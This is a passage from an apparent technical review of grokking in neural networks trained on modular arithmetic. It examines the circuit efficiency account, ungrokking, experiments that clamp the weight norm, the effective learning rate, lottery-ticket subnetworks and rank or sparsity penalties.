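Mehendale and Chopra say that these tests show little more than which change came first, because accuracy stays at 100% for most of training. The tests also used at most four past measurements, which cover 2,000 steps, while the two curves were most strongly related at a delay of 12,500 steps. A Granger test also cannot rule out a common cause that raises accuracy first and lowers rank later. Removing the table could do both, and could also produce the 0.99 correlation in the transformers.

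Sivasankar originally claimed that synchronization causes grokking, based on an experiment that changed weight decay after the units had synchronized. The experiment couldn't show this because it never changed synchronization itself.

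## Testing whether weight decay favors the cheaper circuit

A network that has memorized its training data already answers every training pair correctly, so the order of events can't explain why it would give up its table. Varma and colleagues propose a reason: the algorithm produces the same training answers with smaller weights, so weight decay favors it. Their argument has three premises:

1. **Two solutions:** a table and an algorithm can both fit the training data, but only the algorithm gives right answers on unseen pairs.
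2. **Efficiency:** the algorithm produces larger logits for a given weight norm.
3. **Speed:** the algorithm develops more slowly than the table.

The network memorizes first because it learns the memorizing circuit faster, and it switches later because the computing circuit is more efficient. This explanation is based on comparing the efficiency of two circuits inside the network, not on measuring the complexity of the whole network.

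### How the loss and weight decay reach a balance

For one training example, the cross-entropy loss can also be written as

loss = log(1 + Σ exp(o_y − o\*)),

where the sum now runs over only the wrong answers. Once the network answers correctly, every exponent is negative. Multiplying all the logits by a number above 1 makes each exponent more negative, so the loss falls. The gain shrinks quickly. If the right logit leads 112 wrong ones by 8, the loss is about 0.037, and with a lead of 10 it is 0.005.

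Larger logits usually need larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. Varma and colleagues model decay as a penalty of (α/2)‖w‖², where α is its strength. Training settles where a slight increase in the logits would add as much to the penalty as it takes off the loss.

When two circuits contribute to the same logits, the training loss depends only on their combined output. The network can therefore reduce the weight decay penalty without changing its answers on the training data, by strengthening the circuit that needs a smaller weight norm to produce the same logits and weakening the other.

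How far this exchange goes depends on how quickly a circuit's cost rises with its output. In a ReLU network with κ layers and no biases, the output grows with the κ-th power of the weight norm, so a circuit that has norm P when it produces one unit of output needs a norm of w^(1/κ)P to produce w units. Varma and colleagues prove that if κ is 2 or more, the cheapest circuit ends up producing all the output. If κ is below 2, every circuit keeps a share proportional to

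P^(−2κ/(2−κ)).

For κ = 1.2, the exponent is −3. If the table has P = 2 and the algorithm has P = 1, the algorithm ends up producing eight times as much output as the table. The following combinations all produce nine units in total, so they have the same training loss:

| Output from table | Output from algorithm | Total norm |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 12.5 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 7.8 |
| 1 | 8 | 6.0 |
| 0 | 9 | 6.2 |

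Moving output from the table to the algorithm halves the norm. Removing the table completely would raise the norm slightly, because either circuit can produce a small output with little norm when κ is below 2.

### A simulation with two adjustable circuits

Varma and colleagues tested whether their premises are enough to produce grokking by simulating two circuits with fixed answers. One, the "algorithm", is right on all inputs, and the other, the "table", is right on the training inputs but confidently wrong on the test inputs. Gradient descent adjusts only the strength of each circuit, with κ = 1.2 and a penalty on the norm.

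Each circuit's strength is the product of two numbers, and each number grows at a rate proportional to the other. One number starts at zero for both circuits, while the other starts at 1 for the table and 0.005 for the algorithm. A strength's initial growth rate is proportional to the square of this second number, so the table's strength initially grows 40,000 times as fast as the algorithm's.

| Setting | Table's P | Algorithm's P | Faster at the start | Result |
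|---|---|---|---|---|
| All premises hold | 2 | 1 | table | test loss falls after a delay |
| Algorithm less efficient | 2 | 4 | table | test loss stays high |
| Equal speeds | 2 | 1 | neither | test loss falls along with training loss |

When all the premises hold, the algorithm starts to grow noticeably around step 2,500 and then replaces the table, while the total norm falls. The network's answer to a test input changes from wrong to right when the algorithm becomes stronger than the table, so test accuracy jumps even though the replacement is gradual. Testing the case without the first premise requires no simulation, because test accuracy can't improve if no circuit gives right answers on unseen inputs.

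The simulation shows that these premises are enough to produce a grokking curve, but not that real networks satisfy them. In a real network, the circuits have to form within a shared set of weights, whereas the simulation starts with both circuits already built and sets their learning speeds by hand.

### The critical dataset size

Varma and colleagues explain the difference in efficiency by what happens when the training set gains an example. The network needs additional weight to fit the example only if it doesn't already answer it correctly. An algorithm handles every new example without additional weight, but a table needs a new entry almost every time. The total weight the table needs should therefore grow with the number of examples, while the algorithm's stays constant.

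With only a handful of examples, the table should be cheaper. The two costs then cross at some larger number, which Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that for logits of a given size, the table adds 0.5 to the squared norm per example and the algorithm always takes 400:

| Training examples | Table's cost | Algorithm's cost | Cheaper circuit |
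|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 400 | table |
| 800 | 400 | 400 | neither |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 400 | algorithm |

Doubling the weight decay doubles the penalty on both circuits, so the crossing stays at 800. The theory predicts that decay strength affects how fast the network changes but not which circuit it ends up with. Stronger decay also shrinks the logits, and the prediction assumes that this reduces both penalties in the same proportion.

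Some tasks may have too few possible inputs for memorizing the answers to require a larger weight norm than computing them. That could explain why Power and colleagues' networks never generalized on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, even when trained on 95% of the possible inputs, though they may just have needed more training.

### Measuring the cost of each circuit

To test these predictions, Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. They isolated the table by training networks on random labels. They isolated the algorithm by training on large datasets and checking that waves in a + b − c accounted for more than 95% of the size of the logits. They varied the random seed, weight decay and dataset size, then compared the norms of networks whose right-answer logits were about equally large.

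As predicted, the norm needed to produce a given logit rose with the number of examples in the random-label networks and stayed flat in the algorithm-only networks.

Tests with random labels could overestimate the weight norm needed to memorize true sums, because a table of sums can use one entry for both (a, b) and (b, a). But when the training set holds 10% of all pairs, only about a tenth of its examples also appear in reverse order, so sharing entries would shrink the table by about 5%. A larger uncertainty is whether total norm is the right measure for comparing the circuits. The theory assumes a penalty on the squared norm, but the experiments used AdamW, whose decay limits the size of the largest weight.

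Efficiency also varied widely between seeds, especially for the tables, and the best tables were more efficient than some of the algorithms. Varma and colleagues suggest that networks implement the same method in different ways, for example with different key frequencies, and that some of these are less efficient than others. The critical dataset size therefore differs between runs. In the invented example, an algorithm with a weight penalty of 700 instead of 400 would move the crossing from 800 to 1,400 examples.

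The optimizer may also contribute to this variation. Sager and colleagues found that the effective size of the grokked circuit depended on the learning rule but varied little between seeds. They measured this size by how the circuit was spread across hidden units, so their result doesn't contradict the wide variation in norm.

The critical size also appears to depend on network width. In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024), wider transformers needed fewer examples to reach near-perfect accuracy on addition modulo 113. Extra width may reduce the weight decay penalty on the algorithm more than the penalty on the memorized table. Wider networks might also learn the algorithm sooner, within the same amount of training.

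### Returning a generalizing network to memorization

If weight decay favors the circuit that needs smaller weights, then reducing the weights needed for memorization should reverse grokking. Varma and colleagues call this reversal ungrokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs until the networks generalized perfectly, then continued training on a small subset of those pairs. One set of runs used seven subset sizes between 390 and 1,494 pairs, with ten seeds for each.

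Training accuracy stayed at 100%. Test accuracy fell to nearly zero on the smallest subsets and stayed high on the largest, with a sharp transition between them. Some runs with 800 to 1,000 examples ended with a test accuracy of about 70%. The transition came at almost the same subset size for every strength of weight decay, as the theory predicts. Ungrokking also occurred on nine other arithmetic and permutation tasks, and on most of them the transition point again did not depend on decay strength.

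This result is the strongest evidence for the efficiency account. The algorithm is already in place when retraining begins and gives the correct answer for every remaining training pair, so neither slow learning nor a poor fit can explain why it disappears. Networks often forget an old task when new examples overwrite what they learned, but this experiment only removed examples from the training set. Weight decay alone is also unlikely to have destroyed the algorithm, because stronger decay should then have destroyed it on larger subsets too, yet the transition point stayed the same.

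Repeating the retraining with weight decay set to zero would be a useful control. If the algorithm survived on the small subsets, decay would be necessary for ungrokking. If it disappeared anyway, something other than decay would have to favor the memorized table.

### Networks that generalize only partly

Near the critical dataset size, a network might end up with a mixture of both circuits and answer only some unseen pairs correctly. Varma and colleagues call this semi-grokking. Their theory allows it but doesn't guarantee it, because gradient descent could also produce just one of the two circuits.

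Training on so few examples is extremely slow, so the researchers chose datasets slightly above the estimated critical size, hoping that some random seeds would produce an algorithm that needed unusually large weights or a memorized table that needed unusually small ones. They trained 200 networks, ten for each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050. At least six clearly showed semi-grokking at the end of training, including one with 83% test accuracy.

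Many other runs stayed at intermediate accuracy for millions of steps and then generalized fully. One network trained on 1,532 examples (12% of all pairs) reached 55% test accuracy after 8 million steps. It stayed there for another 10 million steps, until its norm suddenly dropped and its accuracy rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues suspect it had learned a more efficient version of the algorithm. They expect many of the semi-grokked networks would also have generalized fully with more training, so those networks may not be stable mixtures.

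A stable mixture of the two circuits is also hard to explain with the formula for the weight decay penalty. The formula allows a mixture only when κ is below 2, but a ReLU network with a hidden layer has a κ of at least 2. The formula also assumes that both circuits produce the same logits on every training pair. A real lookup table might cover only the pairs on which the algorithm is weak, and a mixture could then have a smaller penalty than either circuit alone.

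The result also depends on the network's initial weights. A new network trained on about 2,000 examples reached 70% test accuracy, but networks that already had the algorithm kept that accuracy with less than half as many. In a related comparison at small dataset sizes, networks that started with the algorithm also ended with lower training loss than those that started with random weights, so the new networks had not found the best available solution. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical dataset size is "an oversimplified concept", because initialization and training affect which circuits a network finds.

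### Grokking without weight decay

Varma and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their explanation is that it relies on weight decay, since some networks grok without it. Prieto and colleagues found that fully connected networks trained on modular addition without weight decay concentrate their weights on a few frequencies, much like networks trained with it. They call this evidence very superficial, but it suggests that the algorithm's structure doesn't depend on weight decay removing the memorized table.

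Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, reports that generalization is suppressed below a weight decay of about 1, however long training lasts. This limit can't be general, because networks have also grokked without any weight decay.

Varma and colleagues reply that pressures other than weight decay may also favor the algorithm, such as implicit regularization, the tendency of gradient descent to favor certain solutions even without an explicit penalty. If the speed of the transition depends on the sum of these pressures, weaker decay would lengthen the delay, but removing it would not necessarily prevent grokking.

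One such pressure has theoretical support. Varma and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Lyu and Li that gradient descent maximizes the margin of homogeneous networks, a class that includes ReLU networks without biases. This margin is measured relative to the weight norm, so it is close to what Varma and colleagues mean by efficiency. A network could therefore become more efficient while its norm grows.

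This also weakens an objection from Singh and colleagues, who argue that generalizing solutions with higher norms contradict the efficiency account. They also report that distillation from a grokked teacher works below the critical dataset size, which they put at about 25% of the pairs because their networks did not grok on less data within 30,000 steps. But Varma and colleagues trained a network on 12% of the pairs, and it generalized after 18 million steps. The 25% figure therefore reflects limited training and doesn't show at what dataset size the two circuits are equally efficient.

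The reply is less convincing for squared loss. Gromov's network grokked with squared loss and no regularization, but squared loss gives the outputs fixed targets, so larger margins don't keep lowering the loss. The small errors that remain after training accuracy reaches 100% could still change the network, but Varma and colleagues don't explain why those changes would favor the algorithm. The reply is also hard to refute because it doesn't specify the second pressure. One test would be to compare the efficiency of tables and algorithms in networks trained without weight decay.

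### Why the algorithm develops slowly

In their efficiency account, Varma and colleagues assume that the algorithm develops slowly, but they leave open why. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) presents its theory as complementary to theirs. Under this combined view, circuit efficiency determines which solution the network ends up with, and the time that regularized training takes to reach a low-norm solution determines the delay.

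*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* tests the assumption by timing the two processes separately. It trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on modular division and measured how long they took to generalize. For comparison, it measured how long they took to memorize random labels with the same information content. Memorization took about

12 × e^(11.1f) epochs,

where f is the share of the network's estimated capacity that the data would fill. A network that would be 10% full needs about 37 epochs, and one that would be 50% full needs about 3,100.

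Small networks generalized faster than they could memorize, and they showed no delay even when they were large enough to memorize the whole table. This matches the simulation in which both circuits grow equally fast. Larger networks memorized first and then grokked. Across ten moduli, the network size at which memorizing and generalizing took equally long correlated closely with the smallest size that grokked consistently (rank correlation 0.988), though grokking typically began at a size about 32% smaller. The generalization times come from ordinary training runs, in which the network may also memorize, so they don't isolate how fast it learns the algorithm.

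*Two Speeds of Learning* suggests that memorization can be fast because the final layer can fit the training answers before the features are good. The paper measured how many random directions were enough to keep groups of inputs with different answers separable, with fewer directions indicating better features. In networks that grokked, about 20% to 80% of the features' improvement on training inputs came before grokking began, as did about 5% to 50% of their improvement on test inputs. These measurements describe the slow improvement in features but don't identify what limits its speed.

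Pracher and colleagues derive a speed limit from the error that weight decay leaves in the training fit. For a network with one hidden layer and squared loss, they approximate the strength Λ of one feature the algorithm needs by

dΛ/dt = 2λ × (ay/(Λ + 2λ) − Λ),

where λ is the normalized weight decay, y is the size of the target in that direction and a measures how strongly the remaining error builds the feature. The first term in the parentheses is growth driven by the error, and the second is shrinkage from decay. Both are multiplied by λ, so weak decay makes the change slow.

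The feature stops growing at

Λ = √(λ² + ay) − λ.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ay = 100 and the network generalizes only when Λ reaches 8. With λ = 1, the feature grows to 9.05, which is enough. With λ = 3, it stops at 7.44, and the network never generalizes. According to this theory, strong decay can prevent generalization, whereas under the efficiency account, decay strength should affect only how fast the network generalizes.

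The theory of Pracher and colleagues also doesn't compare the efficiency of the two circuits. An experiment that only changes decay strength can't easily distinguish the two explanations, since both predict that weaker decay lengthens the delay. Ungrokking is a more informative test, because the equation for Λ has no term for a competing memorized table and so can't explain why a network that already has the algorithm would go back to memorizing.

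Kataria fitted results from a sweep in which 297 networks grokked and found that doubling the training data cut the time to grokking by about three quarters, while doubling weight decay cut it by about 36%. The direction of the data effect fits the efficiency account, because memorizing more examples takes larger weights. However, Varma and colleagues can't explain why the delay grows faster than exponentially as the dataset shrinks.

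### Relative cost and total norm

In ungrokking, reducing the dataset lets the network memorize it as a table with smaller weights than the algorithm needs, and the network returns to the table. This shows that the relative size of the weights two circuits need can determine which one a network keeps. Gning and Dohmatob's solvable model supports the same conclusion, since slight weight decay in that model blocks a correct solution that needs large weights.

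Neither experiment shows that a fall in total norm causes generalization. Weight decay favors whichever circuit produces the same training answers with less norm. On a large dataset that circuit is the algorithm, but on a small enough subset it is the memorized table, so weight decay lowers test accuracy there.

Varma and colleagues also compared networks with similar total norms, retrained on subsets of different sizes. Networks retrained on more data got more of the right-answer logit from the algorithm and less from the table, and their test accuracy was higher. The ratio of the two contributions changed by six orders of magnitude. Networks with similar total norms can therefore generalize well or poorly, depending on which circuit accounts for the norm. Varma and colleagues attributed everything outside the algorithm's waves to the table, which tends to overestimate the algorithm's contribution,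 but this bias is unlikely to explain such a large change.

In one ordinary grokking run, the total norm also began to fall before the computing circuit took over from the memorizing one. The norm peaked around step 200, when training accuracy was already perfect. Between steps 200 and 1,500 it fell while both circuits' logits for the right answer rose, so the early fall did not come from shrinking the memorizing circuit's output. Varma and colleagues suggest that training was removing weights that neither circuit needed. Test loss began to fall only around step 3,500.

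The norm can rise while weight decay helps the network generalize. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* trained a two-layer network on 75% of the pairs modulo 23 with a weight decay of 2. After memorization, the test loss dropped sharply while the norm was still growing. The dominant frequency in each hidden unit kept growing as decay removed the weaker ones. Truong and colleagues held the total norm fixed, and their networks still grokked. A fixed total norm still allows weight to move from the table to the algorithm.

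## Holding the weight norm fixed

In ordinary training, the weight norm falls as the network shifts from memorizing to computing, so a single run can't show whether the fall contributes to the shift. Truong and colleagues kept the norm fixed with a procedure they call clamping. After every optimizer step, they multiplied all the weight matrices by the same factor to return the total norm to a chosen value.

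Truong and colleagues trained a small fully connected network on addition modulo 59, using 40% of the pairs and a weight decay of 1. Without a clamp, this network groks at a weight norm of about 54.6. After memorization, they clamped the norm at 0.85, 1.00, 1.15 or 1.30 times that value. Each clamped run had the same initial weights and training pairs as an unclamped run, and the two were identical until the clamp began. They also kept the optimizer's running averages of past gradients, so the clamp didn't restart the optimizer.

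These are the median onsets over 16 seeds, in steps:

| Norm held at | Learning rate 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 × usual (46.4) | 1,492 | 916 | 697 | 587 |
| 1.00 × usual (54.6) | 4,077 | 2,891 | 1,961 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 × usual (62.8) | 13,426 | 12,317 | 10,221 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 × usual (71.0) | 27,925 | 23,168 | 19,501 | 16,893 |

The networks grokked at every norm in the table, so the shift doesn't require a falling norm. They grokked much later at higher norms.

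### An exponential delay and where it fails

Truong and colleagues fitted the onset step T with

T ∝ e^(αρ),

where ρ is the held norm divided by the usual one. With α = 7.5, each additional 10% of the usual norm multiplies the onset step by e^0.75 ≈ 2.1. At a learning rate of 0.001, the onsets at 0.85 and 1.15 give α = ln(13,426/1,492)/0.30 ≈ 7.3. A denser series of nine norms between 0.85 and 1.25 gave 7.64. Across four moduli from 41 to 71, a single exponent of 7.49 fitted well, although the separate estimates fell steadily from 7.9 to 7.1 as the modulus grew.

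The formula overestimates the delay at the highest norm. Extrapolating from 1.15 to 1.30 gives 13,426 × e^(7.5 × 0.15) ≈ 41,000 steps, about 50% more than the measured 27,925. For p = 41, the formula predicts about 100,000 steps, but the networks took 39,000. The formula also fails at a low norm on a small task. With p = 31 and the norm held at 0.85 times its usual value, the network memorized but did not grok within the training budget, perhaps because the algorithm needs a minimum norm.

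Rounding errors may account for some of the missing delay at high norms. *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (Truong, 2026) repeated two of the clamped settings in 64-bit arithmetic. At 1.15 times the usual norm, precision hardly mattered: grokking began at about 12,800 steps in 32-bit and 12,200 in 64-bit. At 1.25 times, the 32-bit networks grokked at about step 25,400, close to the exponential prediction, but the 64-bit networks had not grokked by step 60,000. In the 32-bit runs, the computed probability of the right answer had rounded to exactly 1 for 31% of the training examples. The exponential is therefore well supported only up to about 1.15 times the usual norm, and it is unclear whether a network held at 1.25 or above would ever grok without rounding errors.

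Networks held at a high norm can grok if they are trained for long enough. At a learning rate of 0.001, no network held at 1.30 grokked within 20,000 steps, but when Truong and colleagues extended training to 160,000 steps, all 12 seeds grokked, the slowest before step 47,000. They had earlier concluded from shorter runs that a high norm prevents grokking.

For free training, *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* gives a logarithmic law instead of an exponential one. The delay is proportional to the logarithm of V_mem/V_post, the squared norm at memorization divided by the squared norm after grokking. At the paper's fitted contraction rate of 0.00141 per step, starting from a 10% higher norm adds only ln(1.21)/0.00141 ≈ 135 steps. The paper also treats a gap between the two norms as necessary for any delay. In a clamped network the two norms are equal, so the formula would predict no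 delay, yet the network held at 1.15 took more than 13,000 steps. Truong and colleagues regard the two laws as complementary, because the logarithmic one describes how long the norm takes to contract and the clamp prevents that contraction.

### One push or a sustained hold

Rescaling the weights once has little effect on when grokking begins, because training soon brings the norm back. When Truong and colleagues set the norm to between 0.70 and 1.30 times its usual value and then released it, the median onset stayed within about 15% of the untouched run's. Starting from small initial weights made little difference for the same reason. But when they held the norm fixed throughout training, at values from 0.90 to 1.15 times the usual one, the onset varied by a factor of 7.3.

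The constant rescaling might itself slow the network down, whatever norm it maintains. To check this, Truong saved networks at step 800, after memorization, and continued each one in four ways:

| Continuation from step 800 | Further steps to grok, p = 59 | p = 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Norm lowered by 13% and held | 1,525 | 1,338 |
| No clamp, so the norm falls | 4,225 | 1,950 |
| Norm held at its current value | 7,200 | 6,600 |
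| Norm raised by 15% and held | 24,162 | 21,600 |

The networks in the last two rows start from the same weights and are rescaled the same way. They differ only in the norm they are held at, so rescaling alone can't explain the threefold difference. The unclamped networks grokked sooner than those held at their current norm, so a falling norm can speed up the shift even though the shift doesn't require it.

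A low clamp is hard to distinguish from stronger weight decay. Truong and colleagues found that networks held below the usual norm grokked at about the same time as free networks whose decay was strong enough to bring them to that norm. They argue that the delays above the usual norm are different, because no weight decay setting reaches those norms. But that comparison used only decays of 1 and above, and in their other free runs, a decay of 0.3 gave an onset norm of 63, the same as the clamp at 1.15. A useful test would be to check whether those free runs grokked as late as the clamped ones.

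### What else changes with the norm

Clamping the norm at a higher value also makes the network's outputs, the logits, larger. This network multiplies three weight matrices in a row, so making every weight 15% larger would increase the logits by up to about 1.15³ − 1 = 52%. Truong measured an increase of 44% for p = 59 and 36% for p = 97 at the onset. Under cross-entropy loss, larger logits leave less error to learn from.

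To separate the effect of the norm from that of the logits' size, Truong divided the logits by a fixed number, the temperature, before computing the loss. The temperature isn't a weight, so changing it doesn't change the norm. For p = 59, raising the norm by 15% had delayed the onset from step 3,675 to step 12,600. With the norm still 15% higher, a temperature of 1.7 moved the onset to step 3,450. The temperature that restored the logits to their original size would put the onset at about step 5,200, removing 83% of the added delay. The figure for p = 97 was 89%. The time to memorize hardly changed, so the temperature did not just speed up all of training.

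Across 12 combinations of norm and temperature, the size of the logits at the onset explained 97% of the variation in the logarithm of the onset step. The norm still made a small difference. Two settings for p = 59 had the same logit size of 20.9, but the one with the higher norm took 13% longer to reach the onset.

Other results make it unlikely that logit size is the whole explanation. When Truong moved weight from the embedding to the output matrix at a fixed total norm, the onset for p = 97 fell from 1,975 to 1,150 steps, though logit size barely changed. In a transformer without layer normalization, a higher temperature again shortened the delay. But the transformer held at the higher norm took 13 times as long to grok as the one at the usual norm, even though its logits were smaller at its onset. With squared loss, where the targets fix the size of the output, a 15% higher norm still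 delayed the onset by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9. For p = 97, about two-thirds of that delay came from slower memorization.

The clamp also changes the pressure on the weights, as the update rules show. *Your LR Schedule May Not Be Principled* (2026) sets the rules for weight decay and for a fixed norm side by side:

weight decay: w ← (1 − ηλ)w + ηu
fixed norm: w ← R(w + ηu) / ‖w + ηu‖

Here η is the learning rate, λ the weight decay, u the optimizer's update and R the chosen norm. Truong and colleagues applied both weight decay and the clamp. Rescaling cancels any factor common to all the weights, so this is equivalent to fixing the norm without decay and using a learning rate of η/(1 − ηλ). For η = 0.001 and λ = 1, that rate is 0.001001, so the only effect of weight decay under the clamp is to raise the learning rate by 0.1%.

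Rescaling the weights to a fixed norm can remove unused weights in place of weight decay. Suppose a network has two weights, 3 and 4, with a norm of 5, and an update raises the first to 3.1. Rescaling to a norm of 5 gives 3.06 and 3.95. The second weight shrinks by 1.2% even though the update did not change it. A network with a fixed norm can therefore still lose its table of memorized answers, as long as training keeps strengthening other weights.

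How fast the network loses the memorized table depends on how strongly the updates increase the weight norm. If the norm would fall without the clamp, the updates increase it less than weight decay reduces it, and the clamp shrinks unused weights more slowly than ordinary decay would. The clamp then both keeps the norm high and slows the shrinking of unused weights, which could explain some of the delay. An experimenter could test this by recording the rescaling factor at every step and comparing networks with different norms whose unused weights shrink equally fast.

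### The effective learning rate

A higher norm also makes each optimizer step smaller relative to the weights. A step of length 0.1 at a right angle to a weight vector of length 10 turns the vector by about 0.57°. If the vector has length 20, the same step turns it by about 0.29°.

The effective learning rate measures the size of a step relative to the weights. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025) defines it as η/‖w‖ for optimizers such as Adam, whose steps depend little on the size of the gradient. For plain gradient descent, it is η/‖w‖², because when a network's output doesn't depend on the scale of its weights, doubling them also halves the gradient. With gradient descent, the longer vector in the example would turn by only 0.14°. *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (2026) points out that η/‖w‖ assumes steps at a right angle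 to the weights, but an optimizer's steps may not be at a right angle.

Lyle and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained transformers without layer normalization on 20% of the pairs in addition modulo 117. They tried a range of learning rates and weight decays, first letting the norm change freely and then periodically rescaling it to its initial value. With a fixed norm, the networks generalized quickly and consistently across seeds. With a free norm, they did so only under strong weight decay. A higher learning rate could make up for weaker decay, and the learning rate had the stronger effect. Lyle and colleagues conclude that the effective learning rate, not the norm by itself, is responsible for grokking.

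The two groups' experimental results are compatible, although that conclusion seems to contradict Truong and colleagues. Both groups found that networks grok with a fixed norm. Lyle and colleagues compared only one fixed norm with training in which the norm was unconstrained. Keeping the norm at its initial value prevents the growth that usually accompanies memorization. This limits the size of the logits and keeps the effective learning rate high, and either effect could explain the fast generalization.

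The clamped networks of Truong and colleagues better separate the effect of the norm from that of the effective learning rate. The effective learning rate is 0.000028 at a norm of 71.0 and a learning rate of 0.002, and 0.000022 at a norm of 46.4 and a learning rate of 0.001. If the effective learning rate set the speed of grokking, the network with the larger norm would grok first, but it took 23,168 steps and the other took 1,492. Raising the learning rate eightfold at a fixed norm shortened the delay by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2. In these networks, the effective learning rate has some influence on the delay but can't explain most of the effect of the norm.

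### Networks with normalization

In a one-layer attention model with layer normalization, where the size of most weights doesn't affect the output, Truong and colleagues found that holding the norm of any one group of weights fixed delayed grokking by a factor of at most about two. Without layer normalization, the delay grew more steeply with the norm than in the fully connected network. The median onset of grokking rose from 718 steps at 0.85 times the usual norm to 6,608 at 1.00 and 73,966 at 1.15, following a power law with an exponent of about 15. At 1.15, the model had seemed permanently stuck when training was limited to 30,000 steps.

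When Lyle and colleagues added layer normalization to their transformer, the networks with a fixed norm stopped generalizing. They attribute this to the attention layer, where normalization produced large inputs that made attention concentrate too sharply on single positions. Because the norm was fixed, the query and key weights could not shrink to make attention less sharp. Applying weight decay to the normalization layers' scale parameters restored grokking.

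In this repaired network, they trained at a low learning rate for up to several hundred thousand steps and then raised it. Raising it to 0.01 caused grokking, but raising it to 0.001 did not. The weight matrices had the same norm in both cases, so this is the best evidence that the effective learning rate can determine whether a network groks within a given number of steps. However, the scale parameters were still subject to decay, so the network as a whole was still under some pressure to shrink.

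Fixing the norm can also mean fixing the length of the activations, the vectors that pass between layers. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (Yildirim, 2026) did this in a transformer and limited the logits to between −10 and 10. On addition and multiplication modulo 113, training and test accuracy rose together. The fixed length didn't speed up generalization on the composition of permutations of five objects, where the networks memorized perfectly but did not generalize on any seed.

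*Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (Hampton, Khan and Khan, 2026) tested the parts of this design separately. Among networks with weight decay that grokked, those with fixed-length activations did so 8 to 37 times sooner, on average, than those without. But some networks grokked without this constraint, and networks that had it but had neither weight decay nor normalized output weights did not grok within 50,000 epochs. Hampton and colleagues note that the constraint also changes the size of the output, so they can't attribute the speed-up to geometry alone.

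Their comparison of embeddings also shows that a network can grok while its embedding stays complex, and that an embedding can become much simpler without reliable grokking. The complete design, which has no weight decay and starts with some Fourier features in place, grokked within about 770 epochs on average in one-layer networks. After 50,000 epochs, the variance in its embeddings was spread over about 80 directions, compared with 23 in ordinary networks, many of which had not grokked. The count of 80 is expected to be high, because without weight decay nothing steadily removes the random initial weights.

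### Sparse subnetworks with the same norm

If the norm were all that mattered, two networks with equal norms would grok at the same time. In *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023) compared ordinary networks with sparse subnetworks they call grokked tickets. To make one, they trained a network until it generalized, removed the smallest weights (60% of the total by default) and reset the rest to their initial values. They then trained this subnetwork.

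On addition modulo 67, the subnetwork's test accuracy rose almost together with its training accuracy. Dense networks with initial weights scaled down to the same norm took much longer to generalize. So did networks with the same number of weights removed, either at random or by three standard methods that choose which weights to remove before training. The advantage therefore came from which weights remained. Subnetworks taken from a network that had not yet generalized did not fully generalize.

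Minegishi and colleagues conclude that weight norm is insufficient to explain grokking. Their experiment supports that, but it doesn't show that the norm has no effect on how quickly a network groks. They matched only the initial norms, which then changed freely, and Truong and colleagues found that a one-time change in norm has little effect anyway. The choice of which weights to keep also came from a network that had already learned to add, and those weights formed periodic patterns suited to the task. This gave the subnetwork a head start that no adjustment of the norm could give a dense network.

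In another experiment, Minegishi and colleagues started from a network that had memorized its training data and learned which weights to switch off, leaving the values of the others unchanged. Test accuracy reached 92% on average after 2,000 epochs, while ordinary training with weight decay reached 100% within 1,400. Switching weights off lowers the norm of the active weights, so the experiment did not hold the norm fixed. It does show that the memorizing network's weights already contained much of the algorithm, and that removing the right ones could reveal it without shrinking the rest.

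## Forcing the network to be simple early

Minegishi and colleagues' sparse subnetworks grok early, but finding one requires first training a network until it generalizes. Sparsity also helps only up to a point. Removing 70% of the weights gave the shortest delay relative to memorization, but subnetworks with 90% removed could not generalize. The case that simplicity causes grokking would be stronger if imposing simplicity helped without any knowledge of the solution.

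Experimenters have tried to keep networks simple early in training in two ways. They can add a penalty, such as one on rank, which still lets the network become more complex if fitting the data requires it. Or they can set a hard limit, for example by building a network whose weight matrix can never use more than 16 directions.

### Penalties on rank and on the number of weights

DeMoss and colleagues got their most compressible networks by adding a rank penalty and weight noise to weight decay. They report that this combined regularizer causes grokking, but weight decay alone also caused it, and they describe no runs that used the penalty or the noise without weight decay. Their experiment therefore shows that the added terms make a grokked network simpler, but not that they cause grokking. Complexity still peaked around memorization, so the regularizer did not keep the networks simple early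 in training.

Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, tested such penalties without weight decay. They trained a fully connected network on 40% of the pairs for addition modulo 97, using one of two penalties:

- **Sparsity:** the ℓ1 penalty adds up the absolute values of all the weights and drives many of them to zero.
- **Rank:** the nuclear norm adds up the singular values of a matrix and drives the weak ones to zero.

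Both penalties produced grokking, and increasing the penalty or the learning rate shortened the delay. With the sparsity penalty, the weight norm rose even as the network generalized.

A model with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose it computes 2w₁ + w₂, has to output 2, and the right weights are (1, 0). Starting from zero, gradient descent first reaches (0.8, 0.4), which also gives 2:

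| Solution | Weights | Sum of absolute values | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized | (0.8, 0.4) | 1.2 | 0.89 |
| Right | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 1.00 |

With squared loss and a learning rate η of 0.1, the remaining error halves at every step, so the model fits the example almost immediately. A sparsity penalty of strength β then moves the weights from the memorized solution to the right one in about 1/(ηβ) steps, or about 100,000 steps for β = 0.0001. Weight decay would leave the model near (0.8, 0.4), because that solution has the lowest norm.

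Notsawo and colleagues prove a delay of this form for plain gradient descent with a small penalty, provided the loss meets a condition near the initial weights. They confirm the result on a task that resembles the two-weight model, recovering a list of 100 numbers, only five of them nonzero, from 30 measurements. For modular addition they use Adam, which the theorem doesn't cover, and report only that stronger penalties shorten the delay.

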